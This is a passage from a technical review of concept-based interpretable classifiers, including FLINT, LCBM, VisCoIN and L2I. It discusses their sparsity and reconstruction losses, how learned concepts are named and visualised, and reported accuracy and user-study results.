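The published formula may weaken the diversity reward further. It sums the entropy and $\ell_1$ penalties over all inputs but counts the diversity reward once, whereas Jain and colleagues average over the batch. If FLINT's code follows the formula literally, the diversity reward has very little influence when the batch is large.

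### Concepts that relabel the classes

The main failure that sparsity can cause is learning one concept for each class, as in the ten-class example. Parekh and colleagues call such concepts class-exclusive and compare them to a reshuffled version of the class scores. These concepts do very well on most of the loss. Only one is active per image, so the entropy is low, and each identifies its class, so the interpreter can match the predictor every time. But the only explanation for classifying an image as a truck would be that the truck concept is active.

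If sparsity is so strong that only one concept is active for each input, each concept always leads to the same class. When concept $j$ is the only active one, the score of class $c$ is $\phi_j(x)\,w_{j,c}$, so the class with the largest weight wins whatever the size of the activation. If the interpreter also agrees with the predictor on every input, concept $j$ can be active only for inputs that the predictor assigns to that class. Pullovers and coats can therefore share a concept such as long sleeves only if at least some of these images activate a second concept that separates the two classes.

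Parekh and colleagues met this failure when they took features from ResNet18's last block or gave output fidelity too much weight. The features in that block are probably so close to the class scores that copying the scores is the easiest solution. In the post-hoc version for CIFAR-10, they had to halve the fidelity weight used in joint training, from 0.6 to 0.3. They also kept the weight of the entropy terms low for ResNet18, because a deep network's hidden layers can compute almost anything and so can easily come to produce class-exclusive concepts.

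Very low entropy and a high reconstruction error are warning signs during training. After training, one can examine each concept directly. *FaCT* (2025) takes the images that activate a concept and computes the entropy of their class labels. A concept that responds to only one class scores 0, and one that responds equally to all 1,000 ImageNet classes scores $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. A long-sleeve concept that responds equally to pullovers, coats and shirts would score $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

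A sound concept can score 0. One concept in *FaCT* responds to fox heads, which are good evidence that an image shows a fox. Others, such as fur and white shirts, occur in many classes. This mixture appeared even in the last blocks before the output, so reading a late layer does not force concepts to be class-exclusive. Collapse is evident when nearly every concept scores close to 0 and hardly any image activates more than one.

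The diversity term gives limited protection against collapse. Parekh and colleagues included it partly to avoid class-exclusive concepts, but it contains no class labels, so it doesn't measure whether classes share a concept. In the ten-class example, training can recover the missing 0.08 of diversity by dividing each class among two or three concepts that are still exclusive to it. Reconstruction, an earlier hidden layer and a moderate fidelity weight probably do more to prevent collapse.

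The published MNIST model may be close to this. It has 14 pairs of a digit and a concept with a global relevance above 0.2. If each of the ten digits has at least one such concept, at least six of them have exactly one. Less relevant concepts may still help to separate the digits, but the short explanations for those six would be close to class labels. The other three main datasets have between 24 and 32 pairs, so their classes have more room to share concepts. On QuickDraw, for example, one concept responds to similar strokes in a dog's ears and mouth and in a lion's mane.

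### How short FLINT's explanations are

Parekh and colleagues compared the conciseness of FLINT's and SENN's explanations on their four main datasets. Using three trained models of each system, they averaged the number of relevant concepts per test image at many thresholds. FLINT's explanations were much shorter. At low thresholds, more than half of SENN's concepts counted as relevant.

FLINT was more concise than SENN even though SENN's $\ell_1$ penalty was 2.56 times as strong, and FLINT remained more concise without the entropy terms. One possible reason is that SENN computes new weights for every image, so it can give a large weight to a concept whose activation the penalty has made small. The count depends on the product of weight and activation, which the penalty does not control.

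To test the entropy terms separately, Parekh and colleagues trained FLINT on QuickDraw with and without them at several $\ell_1$ strengths. Including the terms shortened the average explanation by nearly one concept. That is a large reduction on this dataset, where the versions that take input from a single hidden layer averaged fewer than two relevant concepts at a threshold of 0.2. Agreement with the predictor fell only slightly, as the table of fidelity percentages shows.

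| Terms in the loss | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 2$ | $\eta = 3$ | $\eta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ only | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 84.2 |
| $\ell_1$ and entropy | 91.2 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 82.9 |

Adding entropy lowered fidelity by at most 1.5 points, and at $\eta = 2$ slightly raised it. Increasing $\eta$ from 3 to 5 lowered fidelity far more, by 7.0 points without entropy and 7.9 with it. Adding entropy is clearly a better way to shorten explanations on this dataset than making the $\ell_1$ penalty very strong. The experiment does not separate the effect of low entropy per input from that of diversity across the batch.

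The number of relevant concepts also depended on when the penalties started. On CIFAR-10, explanations averaged 2.6 relevant concepts when the fidelity and sparsity losses started early in training, and 4.5 when they started at the very end. For starting points between these, up to the middle of training, the average varied between 1.9 and 2.6 with no clear trend, so a difference of half a concept between two models may mean little.

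Joint training doesn't seem necessary for short explanations. When Parekh and colleagues fitted FLINT's interpreter to frozen predictors, they found 15 relevant pairs of classes and concepts on MNIST, 28 on FashionMNIST, 24 on QuickDraw and 26 on CIFAR-10, similar to the numbers with joint training. The interpreter can evidently describe hidden layers sparsely even when they weren't trained for that purpose.

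### Setting how often a concept is active

LCBM limits concepts by frequency. Each of its concepts has a probability $\pi$ of being active in a given image, and the third term of its loss compares this with a prior probability $\alpha$ chosen by the designer. The comparison uses the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \alpha) = \pi \log\frac{\pi}{\alpha} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-\alpha},$$

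which is zero only when $\pi = \alpha$.

De Santis and colleagues explain why applying this penalty to each image separately fails. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the penalty is lowest when every concept has a 20% chance of being active in every image. A concept that is certainly present adds 1.61 to the penalty, and one that is certainly absent adds 0.22. But a useful concept for wheels should be almost certainly present for a truck ($\pi$ near 1) and almost certainly absent for a frog ($\pi$ near 0).

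They therefore average $\pi$ over the batch before comparing it with $\alpha$. A concept that is certainly present in a fifth of the images and certainly absent from the rest now incurs no penalty, whereas the per-image version would give an average penalty of 0.50. That 0.50 is the information, in natural-log units, that the image gives about whether the concept is active, and the batch version no longer penalizes it. The loss is also no longer guaranteed to come from a lower bound on the data's probability, because the penalty on the batch average can be smaller than the average of the per-image penalties.

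The batch prior allows confident concepts but does not require them, since a concept with a 20% probability of being on in every image also incurs no penalty. The rest of the loss has to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. It can do so because LCBM samples its on-off scores at random, so a concept at 20% everywhere switches on and off independently of the image and is of little use to the classifier or the decoder.

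The prior sets the proportion of concepts that are active, so their number grows with the size of the layer. At $\alpha = 0.2$, an image would activate about 3 of the 15 concepts LCBM uses for CIFAR-10, but about 22 of the 112 it uses for bird species. Twenty-two concepts are a lot for one explanation, although some of them may have small weights.

The prior does have one advantage over FLINT's diversity term in that it can directly discourage concepts exclusive to one class. With 200 equally common classes, such a concept is active in 0.5% of images, and its penalty is about 0.20. With ten classes, it is active in 10% of images and the penalty falls to 0.04, which is easy to outweigh. On CIFAR-10, LCBM did learn one concept for horses and another for trucks, alongside concepts for dark backgrounds and for animals on light ones.

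Doumanoglou and colleagues limit how often each concept detector is active instead of setting a target frequency. One penalty applies when a detector is active for more than a chosen proportion of image patches, and another when it is active for too few. These penalties discourage concepts that are always or never active. A further term gives more weight to patches that activate many detectors at once, because the average number of active detectors per patch can be low even when a few patches activate many.

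### Removing duplicates and capping the number

None of these penalties stops two concepts from detecting the same thing. For VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues kept the $\ell_1$ penalty, dropped the entropy terms and added a kernel orthogonality penalty. VisCoIN computes each concept from a set of feature maps, using one weight vector per concept. The new penalty pushes these vectors towards right angles with one another, so that different concepts rely on different feature maps.

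They added the penalty after noticing that several concepts relevant to the same class often captured the same feature. It raised accuracy on CUB-200 only slightly, from 79.25% to 79.44%, and they do not report how many concepts were duplicates with or without it. Orthogonal weights don't guarantee different concepts. If two feature maps respond to the same yellow head, one concept can depend on the first map and another on the second, so their weights are orthogonal but their activations are nearly identical.

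Penalising overlap in the activations themselves would be more direct. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) train concept layers for text classification with a term that reduces redundancy, drawing on earlier methods for decorrelating activations. They caution that the resulting concepts need not be statistically independent. Such a term also can't guarantee that classes share concepts, because in a balanced ten-class problem, ten class-exclusive concepts have only a slight negative correlation with one another.

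VisCoIN's explanations use more concepts than FLINT's. On CUB-200, VisCoIN averaged 27.1 concepts per class with a global relevance above 0.2, compared with 10.2 for FLINT. At a threshold of 0.7, the averages were 2.3 and 1.5. The VisCoIN paper attributes FLINT's lower counts to its entropy terms. A higher $\ell_1$ weight could reduce VisCoIN's counts. Raising the weight tenfold left accuracy almost unchanged at 79.54%, while raising it a hundredfold lowered accuracy to 76%. VisCoIN keeps the lower weight mainly to preserve reconstruction, and also because too much compression can make concepts resemble class scores.

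The simplest way to guarantee a short list is to keep the $k$ largest activations and set the others to zero. Parekh and colleagues tried this filter on VisCoIN's 256 concepts. With the 16 most active concepts, accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 79.44% to 59.28%. On a dataset of car models, it fell from 79.89% to 13.38% with four concepts, and still dropped by 2.7 points with 128. Many weakly active concepts evidently matter to these predictions, so an explanation that lists only the strongest few leaves out much of what determines the class.

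The filter selects concepts by activation alone, although a concept's contribution also depends on its weight. It may discard a moderately active concept with a large weight and keep a very active one that hardly affects the answer. The losses might also be smaller in a model trained with the filter, since it could learn to put more information into the concepts the filter keeps. Top-$k$ selection caps the number of active concepts, but the selected concepts can still be duplicates. With $k = 1$, an accurate interpreter has to use class-exclusive concepts.

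## Rebuilding the input from the concepts

The losses for sparsity and agreement with the predictor let concepts respond to anything that separates the classes. One concept could respond to long sleeves in some pullovers and dark collars in others, and neither loss would rise as long as the interpreter still output "pullover". Most systems of this kind therefore add a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input from the concept activations alone, and penalise the difference between the reconstruction and the original.

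For FLINT, Parekh and colleagues use the squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{if}} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \| d(\Phi(x)) - x \|^2,$$

where $d$ is the decoder. To set the weight of this term, they started at 0.8 and raised it until the error fell by at least half during training, which took a weight of 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on QuickDraw. Very high weights could make training fail. The decoder can be much larger than the interpreter. In the ResNet version it has 4.9 million weights, about nine times as many.

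For a given concept layer, the best decoder outputs the average of all inputs that share the same activations, and the remaining error is the variation among those inputs. If the activations encoded only the class, the decoder would output the same average pullover for every pullover. To reduce the error, the activations must also encode differences between pullovers, such as sleeve length.

The squared error weights every pixel equally, regardless of its relevance to the class. Suppose two bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, differ by 0.5 in the 150 pixels of the beak and by 0.1 in 40,000 pixels of sky. In each colour channel, the beak contributes 37.5 to the squared difference and the sky contributes 400. A concept for the brightness of the sky would reduce the error far more than a concept for the beak, although the beak is better evidence of the species.

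### Training without the decoder

Parekh and colleagues tested the decoder's effect by setting the weight of its loss to zero. Explanations stayed concise, but the concepts became much harder to understand. Most had no consistent pattern in either the training images that activated them most or the images generated to show what they respond to. The full model also had a few such concepts.

A likely reason for the difference is that a decoder has to turn each activation into pixels. If a concept responded to sleeves in one picture and collars in another, the decoder would need the other activations to determine which to draw.

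But the evidence is weak, because Parekh and colleagues judged the patterns by eye and did not count how many concepts were consistent in each version. They acknowledge that the effect of this loss "can only be seen subjectively". They surveyed people about the full model's concepts, and running the same survey on the version without a decoder would have given a fairer comparison.

Sarkar and colleagues ran a similar test of FLAEM on CIFAR-10, again judging the result by eye. They show five concepts from a version with the decoder and five from a version without it. The images that activate a concept look alike only in the version with the decoder, which was slightly less accurate. But each of FLAEM's concepts on this dataset matched a single class, so the images looked alike largely because they all showed the same class, such as cats. The test suggests that a decoder makes concepts more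 uniform, but not that it divides classes into recognisable parts.

### Information without meaning

Activations can preserve all the information in a picture and still mean nothing to a person. Suppose one concept measures the amount of vertical stroke in a digit, $v$, and another measures the amount of loop, $l$. A second model could have activations $v + l$ and $v + 2l$. Subtracting the first from the second gives $l$, and doubling the first and subtracting the second gives $v$, so no information is lost. A decoder whose first layer takes weighted sums of the activations can undo the mixing exactly, and so can the interpreter's output weights, so both models would have the same reconstruction error and the same agreement with the predictor.

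Only the sparsity terms can favour the readable version. A digit with a stroke but no loop activates one concept in the first model and both in the second.

Mixing also occurs in practice. One of FLINT's QuickDraw concepts responds mainly to blotted textures. When Parekh and colleagues set its activation to zero and redrew the sketches, the changes suggested that it also signals to the decoder that an animal's head is on the right-hand side, which the label "blotted texture" would leave out.

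### A generator in place of the decoder

A decoder trained on squared error tends to produce blurred images because it averages over everything the concepts leave out. The FLAEM variant by Garg and colleagues instead uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real.

The generator receives the concept activations together with random numbers, or noise, from a normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 this usually means ten activations and ten noise values. In the conditional version, the generator also receives the class label. The loss keeps FLAEM's classification, reconstruction and fidelity terms and adds

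$$\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,n}[\log(1 - D(G(\Phi(x), n)))],$$

where $G$ is the generator, $D$ the discriminator and $n$ the noise. In a standard GAN, training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it.

The table compares the plain decoder with the GAN version that had the highest predictor accuracy on each dataset.

| Dataset | Version | Predictor accuracy (%) | Accuracy from concepts (%) |
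|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain decoder | 91.68 | 90.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 91.82 | 90.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain decoder | 64.46 | 44.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN | 65.49 | 45.05 |

Even these small gains probably overstate the benefit, since Garg and colleagues tried many settings and highlighted the best. On CIFAR-10, only two of 21 GAN versions had a more accurate predictor than the plain-decoder model, and only one had more accurate concepts. On CIFAR-100, predictor accuracy was higher than the plain decoder's in all six versions with the smaller discriminator but lower in all six with the larger one, falling to 58.09% in one case. Training also took 1.4 times as long.

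Accuracy is a poor test of a change meant to improve the concepts. Garg and colleagues illustrate the concepts with the images that activate them most. One concept is for antlers, and another is for the colour white, which images of both ships and cars activate. They don't report the reconstruction error or any test with people.

The design may weaken the link between the concepts and the image. Noise carries no information about the input, but it lets the generator add plausible detail that the discriminator classifies as real. A sharp image of a deer's fur is therefore not evidence that any concept encodes fur. In the conditional version, the generator gets the class from the label, so reconstruction no longer pushes the concepts to encode the class. The concepts could then describe differences within a class instead, but nobody has tested whether they do.

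### Sound components fixed in advance

Learned decoders work poorly for sound. When Parekh and colleagues applied FLINT to audio and generated inputs that strongly activated its concepts, the results were hard to interpret visually and uninformative to listen to. They therefore gave their audio system, L2I (short for *Listen to Interpret*), a decoder whose parts people can listen to.

The method starts from a spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment. Here each moment is a window of about 23 milliseconds. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this table $X$ as a product of two smaller tables,

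$$X \approx WH.$$

Each column of $W$ is a component, a fixed pattern of frequencies such as that of an engine's hum. Each row of $H$ gives the strength of one component over time. Neither table contains negative numbers, so components add together and cannot cancel each other.

For example, two components over three frequencies might have the patterns (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If the first component has activations of 1, 0 and 2 at three successive moments and the second has 0, 1 and 1, the spectrogram's columns are (3, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (6, 3, 2).

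Parekh and colleagues learn $W$ from the training recordings before they train the interpreter, and then freeze it. The interpreter's network reads the last three blocks of convolutional layers in a finished classifier and outputs its own activation table $H(x)$. A second part condenses each row of the table into one number per component, using learned weights over time, and a linear layer turns these numbers into class scores. The training loss is

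$$-f(x)^\top \log g(x) + \alpha \,\|X - W H(x)\|^2 + \beta\, \|H(x)\|_1,$$

with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$ in the first experiments. The first term rewards agreement with the classifier, the second makes the activations rebuild the spectrogram, and the third keeps them sparse. This is the loss for recordings with a single label. The version for several labels uses a separate yes-or-no cross-entropy for each.

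To explain a prediction, L2I computes each component's relevance with FLINT's formula and keeps the components above a threshold. It then filters the original recording. At the third moment in the example, the first component supplies 2 of the 3 units at the middle frequency, so the filter gives it two-thirds of the recording's content there. L2I adds up the relevant components' shares and converts the result back to sound, so a person can listen to the explanation.

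In one test, Parekh and colleagues mixed the sound of a dog barking with that of a baby crying. The classifier predicted "dog", and the explanation consisted almost entirely of barking. When the classifier misclassified another recording of a crying baby as a car horn, the explanation sounded like a car horn, which at least suggests what caused the error.

The filter only divides the recording among the components, so their shares add up exactly to the original even when $WH(x)$ is a poor approximation. Clear playback therefore doesn't prove that the reconstruction is good.

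### How well L2I follows the classifier

The 2022 experiments used two datasets. ESC-50 has 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, including roosters and car horns. SONYC-UST has recordings from noise sensors in New York City, and each can have several of eight labels, such as "engine" or "dog". Parekh and colleagues later added OpenMIC-2018, which has 20,000 music clips labelled with 20 instruments.

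The table shows agreement with the classifier. For ESC-50, this is the percentage of recordings for which both models chose the same class. The other columns use scores suited to several labels, where 1 is perfect. SONYC-UST uses the area under the precision-recall curve, and OpenMIC uses an averaged F1 score. L2I has two versions, one that condenses each row of activations with the learned weights and one that takes the row's maximum.

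| Interpreter | ESC-50 (%) | SONYC-UST | OpenMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2I, learned weights | 65.7 | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| L2I, maximum | 73.3 | 0.866 | 0.906 |
| FLINT | 73.5 | 0.816 | 0.907 |
| VIBI | 27.7 | 0.608 | 0.581 |

Fixing the components doesn't necessarily reduce agreement. On ESC-50, the version of L2I that uses the maximum agrees with the classifier about as often as FLINT does, although FLINT learns its own decoder. But the main version of L2I disagrees with the classifier on a third of the ESC-50 recordings. In those cases, L2I still explains the classifier's choice, using components that led its own output to a different class.

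As with FLINT, much of the agreement depends on access to the classifier's hidden layers. In a single run on ESC-50, the interpreter agreed with the classifier on 65.5% of recordings when its input was three blocks, 57.8% when it was only the last block, and 34.5% when it was the sound itself.

Parekh and colleagues also varied the weight of the reconstruction term on SONYC-UST. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 lowered the reconstruction error from 0.045 to 0.028 and the agreement score from 0.921 to 0.900. Raising it to 100 lowered the error only to 0.027, while agreement fell to 0.612. Too much weight on reconstruction therefore makes the interpreter much less faithful to the classifier.

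### Making the interpreter the classifier

In their 2023 by-design version, Parekh and colleagues train the classifier and the interpreter together, and the interpreter makes the final prediction. The loss adds the classifier's error on the true labels to the three terms above. The table reports the same kinds of score as before, now calculated against the true labels.

| Model | ESC-50 (%) | SONYC-UST | OpenMIC |
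|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.5 | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| FLINT's interpreter | 75.3 | 0.556 | 0.827 |
| L2I, by-design | 70.1 | 0.581 | 0.825 |
| L2I, post-hoc | 65.4 | 0.567 | 0.825 |
| L2I, labels applied to the interpreter only | 64.4 | 0.563 | 0.746 |
| APNet (learned example sounds) | 63.6 | 0.422 | 0.563 |
| NMF, components tuned for the task | 46.7 | 0.431 | 0.699 |
| Plain NMF | 39.4 | 0.373 | 0.659 |

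Parekh and colleagues describe the by-design model's performance as generally comparable to the ordinary classifier's. This is fair for two of the datasets, but on ESC-50 the model loses 12.4 points. FLINT's interpreter loses 7.2 points on the same dataset, so the fixed components can account for only part of the gap.

The by-design interpreter learns to match the classifier, and only the classifier learns directly from the labels. Training the interpreter on the labels instead gave worse results on all three datasets, which supports FLINT's original idea that an unrestricted predictor is useful even if someone discards its output after training.

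Plain NMF measures how much of each component a recording contains, averages the amounts over time and applies a linear classifier. L2I's interpreter has almost the same form, yet in the last two rows it is 31 points more accurate on ESC-50. Parekh and colleagues present the difference as an advantage of deep networks. But if L2I's activations simply measured the components in the sound, a linear layer should not gain so much from them. The 2023 paper does not discuss this problem. Some of the gap may come from differences in the models' components and in how they combine activations over time. The rest suggests that L2I's activations also carry information about the class that the hidden layers have already computed. The reconstruction term allows this because the fit is imperfect and components with overlapping frequencies can often replace one another.

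A listener would then hear the right component without knowing why its activation was high. For example, the activation for a barking sound might be high partly because the classifier had already detected a dog from other evidence.

### Listening studies

Parekh and colleagues asked 15 people to compare L2I with SLIME, a variant of LIME that selects stretches of a recording. Each person was given ten city recordings with their predicted classes and rated, from 0 to 100, how well each explanation matched the part of the sound belonging to that class. They preferred L2I for music, dogs and alert signals, preferred SLIME for machinery impacts, and had no clear preference for the other classes. SLIME could select only whole half-second chunks in this test, so it could not remove a background hum that continued throughout a bark. L2I can remove such a hum because it also filters by frequency.

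Listeners preferred later methods to L2I. *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023) reports that 22 people consistently preferred its explanations to L2I's on four sound mixtures from L2I's website. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) used the same four mixtures with 15 people. L2I averaged 55.1 out of 100, and versions of the paper's method, L-MAC, averaged 59.1 to 63.7. The gap was wider on five new mixtures, where L2I averaged 50.8 and the L-MAC versions averaged 64.0 to 67.2. A 19-person study in *LMAC-TD* (2024) also rated L2I lower. The developers of the competing method ran each of these studies, just as L2I's developers had run the first listening study.

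L-MAC does not use concepts. It trains a network to choose which parts of the spectrogram to keep, so that the classifier stays confident when it is given those parts and loses confidence when it is given the rest. L2I's restriction to a fixed set of components may therefore reduce sound quality.

Ratings of this kind show whether an explanation sounds like the predicted class, not whether the classifier relied on that sound. For example, Paissan and colleagues trained L-MAC further to keep its output closer to the original recording, which raised its ratings but lowered most of its scores on tests that remove parts of the sound.

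### What each decoder requires of a concept

FLINT's decoder requires only that the activations together help predict the pixels. It is trained jointly with the concepts and adapts to whatever they encode, so a single activation need not correspond to a single pattern. The GAN requires less of the concepts, because noise and sometimes the label can supply information they leave out. In both cases, a person has to work out afterwards what each concept means.

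In L2I, each concept has a known sound that is fixed before the interpreter is trained. An activation can be wrong about how much of that sound is present, but training cannot change the sound. This also limits what a concept can be, because each component has a single pattern of frequencies. A siren that rises in pitch needs several components, and a rhythm is a pattern in the activations rather than a component. A component also doesn't have to match anything a person would name. On the noisy city recordings, the ordinary procedure produced many components that were mostly noise, so Parekh and colleagues first learned ten components for background noise and then ten more for each class. Some noisy components remained.

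The same approach would be difficult with pictures. An engine's hum occupies the same frequencies whenever it occurs, while a wheel can appear anywhere in a photograph, at any size, so no fixed pattern of pixels represents it. Kůr and colleagues describe an image method, ICE, whose decoder is also a weighted sum of learned patterns. But ICE rebuilds the output of a hidden layer, where the patterns have no visible form, so people have to work out what they mean from example images and highlighted regions.

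## Finding out what each concept stands for

Training without concept labels produces a set of numbered functions with no names. For example, concept 24 in FLINT's clothing model had no name until its designers looked at pictures and chose "long sleeves". Naming can introduce errors into an explanation even if every relevance score in it is correct.

### The images that activate a concept most

The simplest method is to sort the training images by a concept's activation and look at the top few. For LCBM, De Santis and colleagues show the top seven for each concept. For FLINT, Parekh and colleagues take the top three from each class for which the concept has high global relevance. Sampling by class helps when classes share a concept, because the strongest activations overall might all come from pullovers even though coats activate the concept too.

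Images that activate the same concept usually have several things in common. The sandals that most strongly activated one clothing concept all had heels, and the dogs that most strongly activated one CIFAR-10 concept were all white. The dog concept could respond to white fur, a dark nose on a pale face, or the outline of the head, and the three dog photographs fit all of these possibilities.

The top images are also extreme cases. When LCBM learned to add pairs of digits, one of its concepts stood for the digit 9, and the images that activated it most strongly were consistently pairs of nines. Someone who saw only those images might conclude that the concept is active only when both digits are nines. Weaker or mistaken activations are even harder to anticipate. LCBM's truck concept was also active for a turtle, which no one would expect from a column of truck photographs.

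### Enhancing the pattern in a dimmed image

Activation maximisation looks for the part of the image that matters by keeping the network fixed and changing the pixels until the concept responds strongly. FLINT's version searches for the image $x$ that maximises

$$\lambda_\phi\, \phi_j(x) - \lambda_{tv}\, \mathrm{TV}(x) - \lambda_{bo}\, \mathrm{Bo}(x).$$

The first term is the concept's activation. The total variation, $\mathrm{TV}$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages speckle. The last term, $\mathrm{Bo}$, keeps pixel values within a normal range. The three terms have weights 2, 6 and 10 for each of the digit, clothing and sketch datasets, and 2, 20 and 20 for CIFAR-10.

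The search starts from one of the top training images, with every pixel multiplied by 0.3 (0.4 for CIFAR-10). It then follows the gradient of this objective for 300 steps, starting with a step size of 0.05 and halving it every 50 steps. To explain a single prediction, Parekh and colleagues run the same search from a dimmed copy of the image being classified.

Dimming the image leaves a faint version of the pattern, with room for the search to brighten it. A blank image would be a worse starting point because when a concept is completely inactive, small pixel changes often leave its activation at zero, and the gradient then gives the search no direction.

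For the heeled sandals, the procedure mainly enhanced a thin diagonal stroke surrounded by empty space, and for the white dogs it enhanced the area around the eyes and nose. These patterns are much more specific than "heels" and "white dogs". Part of each result comes from its starting image, so one enhanced image is weak evidence compared with the same pattern emerging from several, preferably of different classes. In the bird model, FLINT's designers found concepts for red heads, blue faces and long orange or red legs in this way.

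The activation maximisation objective doesn't require the image to look like a real photograph, and on large images the method tends to scatter repeated fragments of a pattern across the frame. In their later paper on VisCoIN, Parekh and colleagues show FLINT's image for a concept they identify as a yellow head, and concede that a viewer could hardly recognise the concept from it.

Another way to find out what a concept stands for is to set its activation to zero and have the decoder redraw the image, as FLINT's designers did for the blotted-texture concept. Two concepts that mattered for sketches of cats had similar enhanced images, both showing the face and ears, but in the redrawn images one seemed to represent mainly the left ear and the other the right. Parekh and colleagues warn that this method doesn't always work, because information about one feature may be spread over several activations.

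### FLINT's survey

Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people to find out whether they saw the same patterns in ten of the 24 concepts in the QuickDraw model. For each concept, respondents saw the top three sketches from every relevant class, their enhanced versions and a short description. They rated how much they agreed that the description matched the patterns in the enhanced images. Four of the ten descriptions were deliberately false, and most of these named a part of the object that the enhanced images did not emphasise.

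| Description | Agreed | Disagreed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (6 concepts) | 77.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| False (4 concepts) | 8.8% | 83.7% | 7.5% |

The false descriptions make this a much better test than asking people whether they found the concepts clear, because respondents who agreed with everything out of politeness would have accepted the false ones too. The difference between 77.5% and 8.8% is large even for a survey with only 120 answers about correct descriptions and 80 about false ones.

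But the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, from their own understanding of the concepts, and respondents only had to accept or reject them. Checking whether a picture emphasises an ear is easier than working out unprompted that several pictures have the ear in common. At least 16 of the 20 respondents had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics, and 17 were aged 24 to 31. The researchers also chose the ten concepts, and if they left out the model's few inconsistent ones, the survey overstates how readable the whole layer is.

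### Drawing concepts with an image generator

VisCoIN replaces FLINT's decoder with a pretrained generator of realistic images, usually StyleGAN2-ADA. The generator turns lists of numbers, called latent vectors, into an image, and a gradual change in the numbers produces a gradual change in the image. The classifier, usually ResNet50, is also pretrained, and VisCoIN keeps both networks fixed.

Training adds three smaller parts. A concept network $\Phi$ reads three hidden layers of the classifier and computes 64 concepts for photographs of faces, or 256 for birds and cars. A linear output turns these concepts into class scores, as in FLINT. A translator $\Omega$, made of linear layers, turns the concepts into latent vectors, and the generator $G$ draws the reconstruction:

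$$\tilde{x} = G(\Omega(\Phi(x))).$$

The reconstruction loss has four terms,

$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2 + \|\tilde{x} - x\|_1 + \beta\, \mathrm{LPIPS}(\tilde{x}, x) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}), f(x)).$$

The first two terms compare pixels. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, so it penalises a blurred feather more sensibly than a pixel-by-pixel error. The last term is a cross-entropy (CE) between the frozen classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and for the original, and it pushes the generator to include whatever the classifier used to recognise the bird. Parekh and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3 and $\gamma$ to between 0.05 and 0.2. The loss also contains the output-fidelity, sparsity and orthogonality terms, and a penalty that keeps the latent vectors close to the generator's average.

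Setting the weight $\gamma$ of the reclassification term too high can make the generated picture less like the original. On the bird dataset, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the perceptual distance between the two from 0.545 to 0.607. Parekh and colleagues suggest that the generator may be adding spurious details that satisfy this term.

A user can see what a concept stands for by multiplying its activation for an image by a factor $\lambda$, leaving the other activations unchanged, and generating a new picture. A factor of 0 removes the concept, 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, and 4 exaggerates the concept strongly. Because the translator is linear, increasing $\lambda$ moves the latent vectors along a straight line. The designers found the results reliable up to a factor of 3 or 4. Much larger factors move the latent vectors too far from the average for the generator to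 produce reliable pictures.

For the bronzed cowbird, a species with red eyes, raising one activation fourfold made the red eye larger. Subtracting the ordinary reconstruction from the exaggerated one helps locate such a change, although a concept that darkens feathers requires the reverse subtraction. These reconstructions are easier to interpret than FLINT's enhanced images because the viewer compares two similar pictures of the same bird.

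The method also revealed a concept in the face model that mixed two features. Raising its activation made the eyes squint more and the beard heavier. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge they cannot guarantee that a learned concept matches a human one or contains nothing else. A clear picture at least gives the user a chance to notice such a mixture, which the label "beard" would hide.

### What the generator can and cannot show

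The table compares reconstructions from FLINT's decoder with those from VisCoIN. Lower values are better in every column. FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones.

| Dataset | System | Squared error | Perceptual distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | FLINT | 0.051 | 0.533 | 30.45 |
| Faces | VisCoIN | 0.094 | 0.405 | 8.55 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | FLINT | 0.113 | 0.712 | 53.16 |
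| Birds (CUB-200) | VisCoIN | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| Cars | FLINT | 0.121 | 0.697 | 64.16 |
| Cars | VisCoIN | 0.179 | 0.488 | 6.77 |

FLINT has the lower pixel error on all three datasets, as expected, since its decoder is trained only on that error. VisCoIN's pictures look more like the originals by the perceptual measure and much more like real photographs by FID. FID can be misleading here, though, because pictures can become more realistic while resembling their inputs less. When Parekh and colleagues cut the number of bird concepts from 256 to 64, FID improved from 15.85 to 6.3, but the perceptual distance worsened from 0.545 to 0.624.

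The reconstructions also lose detail that matters for classification. VisCoIN's interpreter correctly classified 79.44% of the original bird photographs but only 58% of their reconstructions.

The concepts determine only part of the picture. StyleGAN2-ADA uses 14 latent vectors for an image of this size, and they control features from coarse layout to fine texture. The concepts set the middle nine, and a separate list of numbers that isn't used in the prediction sets the first three and last two. This made the bird reconstructions closer to the originals, lowering the perceptual distance from 0.584 to 0.545. But those five vectors stay the same when a user changes a concept, so the picture may not show the concept's effect on pose, overall shape or the finest detail. The generator also can't show a feature that it hasn't learned to generate.

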